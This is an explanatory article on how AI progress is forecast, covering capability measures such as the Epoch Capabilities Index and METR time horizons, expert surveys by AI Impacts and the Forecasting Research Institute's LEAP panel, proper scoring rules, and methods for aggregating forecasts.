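# Forecasting AI Progress with Prediction Markets, Futures and Expert Panels

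## What a forecast of AI progress measures

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effect on things like company revenue or the risk of cyberattacks. Individual researchers have made such forecasts since the field began, and several organisations now collect them in bulk. Some survey experts, some run websites where anyone can enter a probability, and some run prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so the price works as a rough probability. Each method combines many people's opinions into a single number, the aggregate forecast.

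People in the field use the word "index" for two different numbers. A capability index uses test results to measure what AI systems can do now. A forecast index summarises one or more forecasts, from people or markets, of what AI will do later. The two are easy to confuse because they are often in the same units, just as tomorrow's forecast temperature is in the same degrees as today's reading.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates existing AI models on their test results. Prices in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, forecast the index's record at the end of the year. In late March 2026, traders gave about a 33% chance that the top score would be 175 or more. By mid-April they gave about 45%, even though the list of record-holders kept by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, has no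 new entry between those dates.

### What AI systems can do now

The simplest capability measure is a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Benchmarks are convenient to forecast because anyone can look up the score afterwards. A typical one is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Around the end of 2024, the best AI score was 2%, which rose to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier for the model it announces.

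A benchmark in that condition is saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further progress no longer shows up in the score. Attention then shifts to newer tests, where a record may last only weeks. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work done through a computer's command line, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 74.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model nine points above GPT-6 Astra, which would be about 77% if both companies ran the test the same way. They may not have, and the setup can change a score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark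 ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Epoch AI built the ECI to get round saturation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, and borrows its logic from the methods that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s, which is how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

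score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a much more capable one should score close to 100%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. A good score on a hard benchmark therefore raises a model's estimated capability a lot, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models score poorly on it. This method also lets Epoch AI compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' results link the benchmarks.

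The index's scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the other widely used capability measure. Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. If the five-point rule still holds, the time horizon is doubling about every four months.

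Among models released up to early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the record may well be higher. The intervals are wide enough that the order of the top few models is often uncertain, and scores can change when Epoch AI refits the whole system to new data.

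A single number also averages over very uneven abilities. The forum post *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the same kind of data into four axes. AI models outscored every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning. Human experts still led on "fluid intelligence", and in the summer of 2026 the best models were only about level with skilled generalists at acting independently. Such a split depends on modelling choices, and four of the post's ten statistical runs reached a somewhat different answer. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the ECI, describes the work as an early attempt.

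METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, measures capability in units that are easier to picture. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is much shorter.

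The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a human, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its reliability varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The humans used for comparison are like new hires, because they start each task without background knowledge of the project. The tasks are also tidy and can be marked by a computer, unlike the work in most jobs.

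The measure became famous for its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Forecasters can extend that trend, but METR now has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. The latest value on its page, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In June 2026 METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. To predict next year's 50% horizon, a forecaster has to guess both how capable the AI will be and how many long tasks METR will have.

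### Whether, when and how much

Forecasters can estimate the value one of these measures will have on a given date (a quantity question), the date when it will reach a given value (a date question), or the probability that it will reach a given value by a given date (a probability question).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes quantity and date questions on the same subject. In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) about METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in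 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

A date forecast contains probability forecasts. The expert's median date of 2030 means the expert sees a 50% chance that an AI model will reach an eight-hour horizon by the end of that year. A full date forecast gives a probability for every year, but most reports quote only the median, and two people with the same median can give very different probabilities for next year.

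Some date forecasts are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat them. The institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most mental work, though the exact definition varies from question to question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year, 2050, assumes that this happens, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their forecast. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% (80% of 50%) than 50%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

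### One question from wording to result

The steps between a question and its score are easiest to see in a question that has already been resolved. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress during 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated several kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

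The wording relied on OpenAI's definitions. "High" meant a model that would let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or would give anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help in creating such a threat. Some respondents gave reasons for their probabilities. According to Epoch AI, many argued that models would struggle to invent novel threats, which seems to have been correct, but they wrongly doubted that models could do much for non-experts.

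The next step is aggregation, which combines the answers into a single forecast. The median, or middle answer, was 30%, but other ways of combining the same answers could have given a different figure. The last step before scoring is resolution, which means deciding how the question came out under rules fixed in advance. This question resolved Yes because OpenAI's rating had risen to high. A companion question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody can score the forecasts on it.

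### Scoring a probability

The 30% forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, but it was closer to the outcome than 10% would have been, and a sensible score should reflect that. The most common score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Anna's Brier score is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and Ben's is (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49. The survey's median also scored 0.49 on the OpenAI question. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. Anna's log loss is 2.30 and Ben's is 1.20.

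| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Log loss, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log loss, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% (Anna) | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% (Ben) | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat probabilities near 0 and 1 very differently. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, so if an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores only slightly worse than one who gave it 1% (0.998 against 0.98). Their log losses are further apart, at 6.91 and 4.61, and a forecaster who gave the event a probability of zero, even by a typing error, gets an infinite loss. The logarithmic rule therefore distinguishes better between forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% may decide whether anybody prepares.

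Both rules have a property that many obvious alternatives lack: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Statisticians call such rules proper. Suppose Ben really believes the chance is p and considers reporting q instead. By his own lights he will score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Averaging the two gives an expected Brier score of

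p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Ben can't control the first part of his expected score, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second part is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the probability he reports, q, equals the probability he believes, p. If Ben believes 30% and reports 30%, he expects a score of 0.21. If he reports 10% to match the crowd, he expects 0.25, which is worse. A similar calculation works for the log loss.

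If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, and Ben believed 30% but reported q, his expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest when q is zero. Under this rule, anyone with a belief under 50% would do best to report 0%, and anyone above 50% to report 100%. Prizes can also encourage extreme forecasts, even when the scoring rule is proper. If only first place wins a prize, an extreme forecast that might turn out right has a better chance of winning than an honest one that will finish mid-table.

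Anna's poor score doesn't prove that her 10% was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Judging her would take many forecasts, which could be checked for calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she has given 30% to fifty events, about fifteen of them should have happened. But calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. If it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score and the log loss reward both calibration and the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones.

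The calibration of forecasts of AI progress is hard to check because few questions have resolved and their outcomes are correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can raise the outcomes of questions on mathematics, coding and cybersecurity in the same month, so ten questions may provide little more information than two or three independent ones.

Forecasts of quantities and dates can be scored the same way if forecasters give probabilities for a set of ranges. In mid-April, Manifold's traders put 18% on a top ECI score between 165 and 170, 28% on 170 to 175, and smaller or similar amounts on the other ranges. If the record were 167 at the end of the year, their log loss would be 1.71, because they gave the correct range 18%. A median alone, such as "2050", is much harder to score. Once the date is known, one can measure how far off the median was, but not whether the forecaster was suitably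 unsure.

Anyone using these numbers faces three questions. Can they track AI progress, including the parts that no benchmark captures? How do people produce them, and how can anyone check them before the outcomes are known? Could a government act on them in time to matter?

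## Expert panels: who is asked, and how the wording changes the answer

The most direct way to forecast AI progress is to ask people who work on AI. Two large projects do this differently. AI Impacts, a research group, sends a short questionnaire to thousands of published researchers every year or every few years and analyses the responses. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same 339 experts a few questions roughly once a month and also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

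### Who gets asked

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it uses publication as the test of expertise. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from five leading AI conferences and one leading journal. That was about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and the group pays respondents $50.

A survey like this can mislead if people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and later checked for signs of bias. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had barely thought about the matter gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is reassuring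 about the risk figures but less so about the dates, where AI Impacts did find a small bias. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level machines earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

The results of the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the outlets it draws on.

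LEAP's organisers relied much more on picking experts by hand. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the organisers wanted the people a policymaker would be likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. The 339 experts are those who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

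| | AI Impacts, 2023 | LEAP, first three surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,778 published AI researchers | 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers |
| Participation | 15% of those contacted | About 7% of those on the sampling lists (280 of 4,013) |
| Pay per expert | $50 | $166.67 a survey, plus prizes for accuracy |
| Time taken | About 15 minutes | 44 minutes (median) |
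| Frequency | Four rounds in eight years | About monthly |

The extra time and money produce longer answers, and perhaps more careful ones. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and superforecasters, who receive half the experts' fee, spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey. The prizes use proper scoring rules, which reward honest answers. AI Impacts pays the same whatever the answer, and it would struggle to reward accuracy on many of its questions because the events are so distant.

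The people who answer LEAP's surveys also differ from those it targets. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of those who answered the first survey. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. To correct for this, the institute counts a lab employee's answer about double and an effective altruist's less than half. A computer adjusts the weights until the panel roughly matches the target group on these and several other characteristics. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences between the lab employees who answered and those who didn't.

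The type of expert asked seems to make little difference. On LEAP's questions, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts did. The experts differed more from the public and from the heads of the leading AI companies. The median expert expected AI to help with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The company heads expect far faster progress than either group.

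### Asking for a range

A single best guess doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is, so both surveys ask for several points on each person's probability distribution. For most quantities, LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For the share of working hours, the median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%, so the typical expert gave about a 50% chance that the share would be between 9% and 28%.

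The institute also shows panellists background figures before they answer. This saves them research but can cause anchoring, the tendency to keep an answer close to a number or description one has just read. On this question, panellists saw a current level of 2%, but a later version of the source paper implied about 4%. Someone who reasoned "perhaps nine times today's level" would have answered 18% from the first figure and 36% from the second.

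AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asks the other half for the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and read off the year at which the average reaches 50%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used this method to turn 1,714 sets of answers into a single year, 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

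### Tasks or occupations

The 2023 AI Impacts survey puts "high-level machine intelligence" at 2047. It defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point when every occupation could be fully automated. It assigns many of its questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should be similar.

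Experts' forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every job are decades apart. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
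| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey.) The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016. Nobody knows what causes it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives several possible explanations, which Bouchard (2025) quotes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows questions on particular jobs, and thinking about how a machine would replace a surgeon, for example, may make people more cautious about the whole economy. Some respondents may also think of "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as mostly mental.

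Another possible explanation is that people hear "automation of occupations" and imagine employers actually replacing their staff, which would take longer than inventing the machines. The survey asks only whether automation would be feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes the occupations date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers taking a fifteen-minute survey have less time to study the wording, so they can make the same mistake.

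The 56-year gap between the two wordings is much larger than the changes that usually make the news. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the date for all tasks moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. Because each question kept nearly the same wording, these shifts are some evidence that researchers had become more bullish. But the surveys give little reason to prefer either date as a statement of when researchers expect machines to match people, so quoting only one can mislead.

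The two versions of the question produce closer dates at low probabilities. In the 2023 forecasts, machines had a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027, and full automation of occupations had a 10% chance by 2037. For someone deciding how soon to prepare, this ten-year gap may matter more than the 69-year gap at the 50% level.

Rewording doesn't always have such a large effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control in three slightly different ways, and the median was 5% or 10% each time. The answer format can matter a great deal, though. Bouchard cites an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million,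 a 750,000-fold difference.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known wording problem is in a question about the overall speed of AI progress. The first survey, in summer 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult scientific problems. The "moderate" scenario lies between them.

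The survey reported by Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's forecast was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues reported these forecast vote shares as the chances that the average expert gave each scenario.

A share of votes and a probability can be very different. Bouchard, who spotted the mistake, compares it to an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how far apart the answers could be for a single, perfectly logical expert. Suppose this expert believes that

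- progress has a 23% chance of being rapid;
- if it is rapid, the panel has a 90% chance of saying so;
- if it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of calling it rapid.

An expert who thinks the question is simply about AI will answer 23%. One who thinks it asks for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice has to add the two ways that could happen:

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

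The actual question, about the share of votes, needs slightly different assumptions. Take a panel of 57 people. If progress is rapid, about 51 of them (90%) will say so, and if it isn't, about 11 (20%) will say so anyway. (titotal writes 49 and 13, but the post's results follow from 51 and 11.) The best answer now depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expert should give the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

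(0.23 × 51) + (0.77 × 11) ≈ 20 votes, or 35%

If the penalty is the absolute error, the expert should ignore the less likely outcome and answer 11 votes, or about 20%. The institute uses squared errors, so the best answer would be 35%.

| How the expert reads the question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
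| What share will choose "rapid"? (squared error) | 35% |
| What share will choose "rapid"? (plain error) | 20% |

A reader of the published result can also run the calculation backwards. If the experts answered the question as the survey asked it, and shared this imaginary expert's view of the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply a probability of rapid progress of only (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If they expected 10% rather than 20% of panellists to choose "rapid" wrongly, the implied probability would be about 16%. If they misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, it would be 23%.

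Some panellists misread the question, as David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said publicly. The question, including the scenarios, runs to three and a half pages and doesn't end with a reminder of what it is asking for. It seems unlikely that many panellists worked out the best response to a squared-error penalty. The published average is probably a mixture of answers to several questions, and nobody can now separate them.

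### The correction and the defence

By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the paper and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute still defends the design. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid, and no official statistic will settle it. A panel vote gives a definite answer, which lets the institute score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps to run the panel, also argues that the question separates forecasts from personal quirks. For example, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens might still give a useful forecast of his colleagues' verdict, even though his own verdict would be useless.

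titotal accepts that a survey should include questions that someone can score, but doubts that a single question can do both jobs. A panellist who answers 50% might believe that rapid progress is a coin toss and that the panel will recognise it. Or they might think the panel votes at random. titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability first, and then asking separately what the panel will decide.

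That would have been better, and it would have added only a line or two to an already long survey. The institute's last defence, that the error has little effect on the rest of the paper, is stronger. This was one question out of 18, and most of the others concern things like electricity use or benchmark scores. But it was the question closest to what most readers want to know, and people copy sentences like "experts give rapid progress a 23% chance" into other reports.

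Settling a question by a later vote also poses a practical problem. LEAP began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a three-year survey, so the institute will have to extend the project or bring the panel back together to hold the vote at the end of 2030. The result will depend partly on who votes, and many of the original members may be missing. Completed expert surveys had already fallen by 23% between the first wave and the second.

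LEAP's more recent question on AGI also relies on the panel's verdict, but panellists estimate the probability of a majority verdict, so they no longer have to convert one kind of percentage into another. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

### Was the slow scenario already fast?

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress, a problem the correction doesn't address. In that scenario, AI can complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and book a week's family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Respondents had no option for less progress than this. Bouchard argues that putting such a future at the bottom of the scale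 leads people to think it is the least they should expect, and so raises all their answers.

Bouchard's best example is household robots. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and users tend to be optimistic about AI, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. That is later than the deadline in LEAP's slowest scenario, although the Metaculus question sets some extra conditions.

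Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied that panellists choose the best match, so one who expects almost no progress can still choose "slow". He also said that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if the experts had thought the slow scenario was a very high bar, they would presumably have given it more than 28%.

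Bouchard rightly replies that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. AI Impacts discovered the gap between tasks and occupations only because it asked about both, and the answers about tasks would have looked sensible on their own. The institute could test for anchoring by giving half the panel a scale that starts with no progress, and Murphy says the institute is running experiments on framing within LEAP.

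Part of the slow scenario now looks less ambitious, though the part about robots does not. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, twice the length of the scenario's freelance jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. A panellist in 2030 could easily find that AI has passed the rapid scenario in software but fallen short of the slow one in housework, and their vote would then depend on which of the two they care about.

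### Asking the same people again

The largest recent change in AI Impacts' surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two conferences to six outlets in the 2023 round, so some of the change could come from who answered rather than from people changing their minds. A panel avoids this problem by asking the same people the same question each time.

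LEAP did this for the first time in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, when it repeated a question from the first survey about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

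Both surveys were answered by 264 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the two groups by about half. The institute also reports the public's average, which rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

The size of the change depends on the measure. The share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, but an expert can switch their most likely level by moving a few percentage points from one level to the next. The averages show a more modest shift, as do the individual changes, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

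A survey that recruited new people each time could not have measured those two percentages. The average rose even though most panellists' views stayed roughly the same, and almost as many became much less impressed by AI's prospects as became much more impressed. Some of these changes may not reflect a change of opinion, since people rarely give exactly the same probabilities when asked again nine months later.

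Asking the same question again also repeats any fault in it. If the descriptions of the levels push people towards the middle of the scale, they will have done so both times, so the comparison is better evidence that opinions moved than that level 8 is right. The comparison covers only the people who stayed on the panel. The first three surveys had 399 experts and superforecasters in total, so at least 135 are missing from the comparison, and the institute's average can't show whether they changed their minds.

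## Combining many forecasts into one

Surveys and forecasting websites collect hundreds of answers to each question, but most readers see only one number. That number can vary widely depending on the method chosen to combine the answers.

### Means, medians and log-odds

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their mean is 31%:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

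Their median, the middle answer, is 20%.

Another option is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. To combine the forecasts, take the mean of their log-odds, L̄, and turn it back into a probability:

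p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L̄))

The five people's log-odds are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 1.39. They average −1.11, which is a probability of about 25%.

Extremising pushes this average away from 50% by multiplying L̄ by a number d greater than 1 before converting it back to a probability. With d = 1.5, L̄ goes from −1.11 to −1.66 and the probability falls from 25% to about 16%.

| Method | The five forecasts | The same, with 0.1% in place of 5% |
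|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31% | 30% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Average of log-odds | 25% | 13% |
| Log-odds, extremised by 1.5 | 16% | 5% |

The last column shows how much one confident forecaster can change the combined forecast. When that person moves from 5% to 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, but the log-odds average falls by almost half because their odds drop from 1:19 to 1:999. That is reasonable if they have good information, but not if they chose the number carelessly.

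The mean has the opposite weakness with rare disasters, because one high answer can account for most of it. If four people say 0.1% and one says 10%, the mean is 2.1%, the log-odds average is 0.26% and the median is 0.1%. A report could quote any of these as "the forecast", though the highest is about twenty times the lowest.

LEAP usually reports medians, but Murphy and colleagues use means for the questions about scenarios, because the means of several exclusive outcomes always add up to 100%, while the medians may not. If three experts each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%.

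### When extremising helps

The case for extremising, which means moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, is that each person may know only part of what the crowd knows. The lecture slides *Aggregating Forecasts* give the example of three people who all say 75%, and argue that the best combined forecast is probably higher.

Suppose all three started at even odds, and each then found a different piece of evidence that tripled their odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Somebody who had seen all three pieces would triple the odds three times, to 27 to 1, or 96%. Averaging the three forecasts gives 75%, and extremising that average with d = 3 gives 96%.

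If all three people had read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 75% would already be right. The best value of d is therefore between 1, when the forecasters share all their information, and the number of forecasters, when they share none.

People who forecast AI progress look at the same benchmark scores and the same METR trend, and on a public website they can also see each other's forecasts. This shared information is a reason to extremise only slightly, if at all. Extremising also increases the error when the crowd is already overconfident. A Metaculus researcher found that this had happened on the website's worst-performing questions about AI dates and quantities.

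Past results can suggest a value for d, but they are easy to misuse. Some adjustment would have improved the old forecasts of any crowd that wasn't perfectly calibrated, so the only fair test is whether the same adjustment improves later forecasts.

Extremising away from 50% can move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) defines extremising as moving the average away from a reference value, such as the probability that all the forecasters started from. Suppose an event usually happens 10% of the time, and each forecaster has found different evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. With d = 1.5, extremising away from 50% lowers the average to 22%, although all the evidence supported a higher forecast. Extremising away from 10% raises it to 46%.

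### Metaculus: recent forecasts and good forecasters

The methods described so far count every forecast equally, but Metaculus gives more weight to recent ones. Its users enter a probability, or a whole distribution for a date or quantity, and can change it until the question closes. The site publishes the weighted median as the Community Prediction.

Each user's current forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where n is its position in order from oldest (n = 1) to newest. With 100 forecasts, the newest counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. If the five people in the earlier example had answered in the order 80%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, the weighted median would be 10%, and in the reverse order it would be 40%.

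Forecasts about AI can go out of date overnight. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath rose more than tenfold, and forecasts of that score from the week before became of little use. In a quiet month, though, last week's forecasts may be no better than last month's, and discounting the older ones wastes information. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes a more flexible method, which estimates when the crowd's opinion last changed and gives the most weight to forecasts made since then. In the paper's own tests on geopolitical questions, this method beat the standard ones.

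Metaculus also tried a statistical model, the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted each user's forecasts based on past performance, gave more weight to users with better track records, and extremised the result. The gain was usually small. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI it did clearly better, at 0.182 against 0.207, but on 88 questions about AI dates and quantities it did slightly worse, according to Metaculus staff. The company retired it in November 2024.

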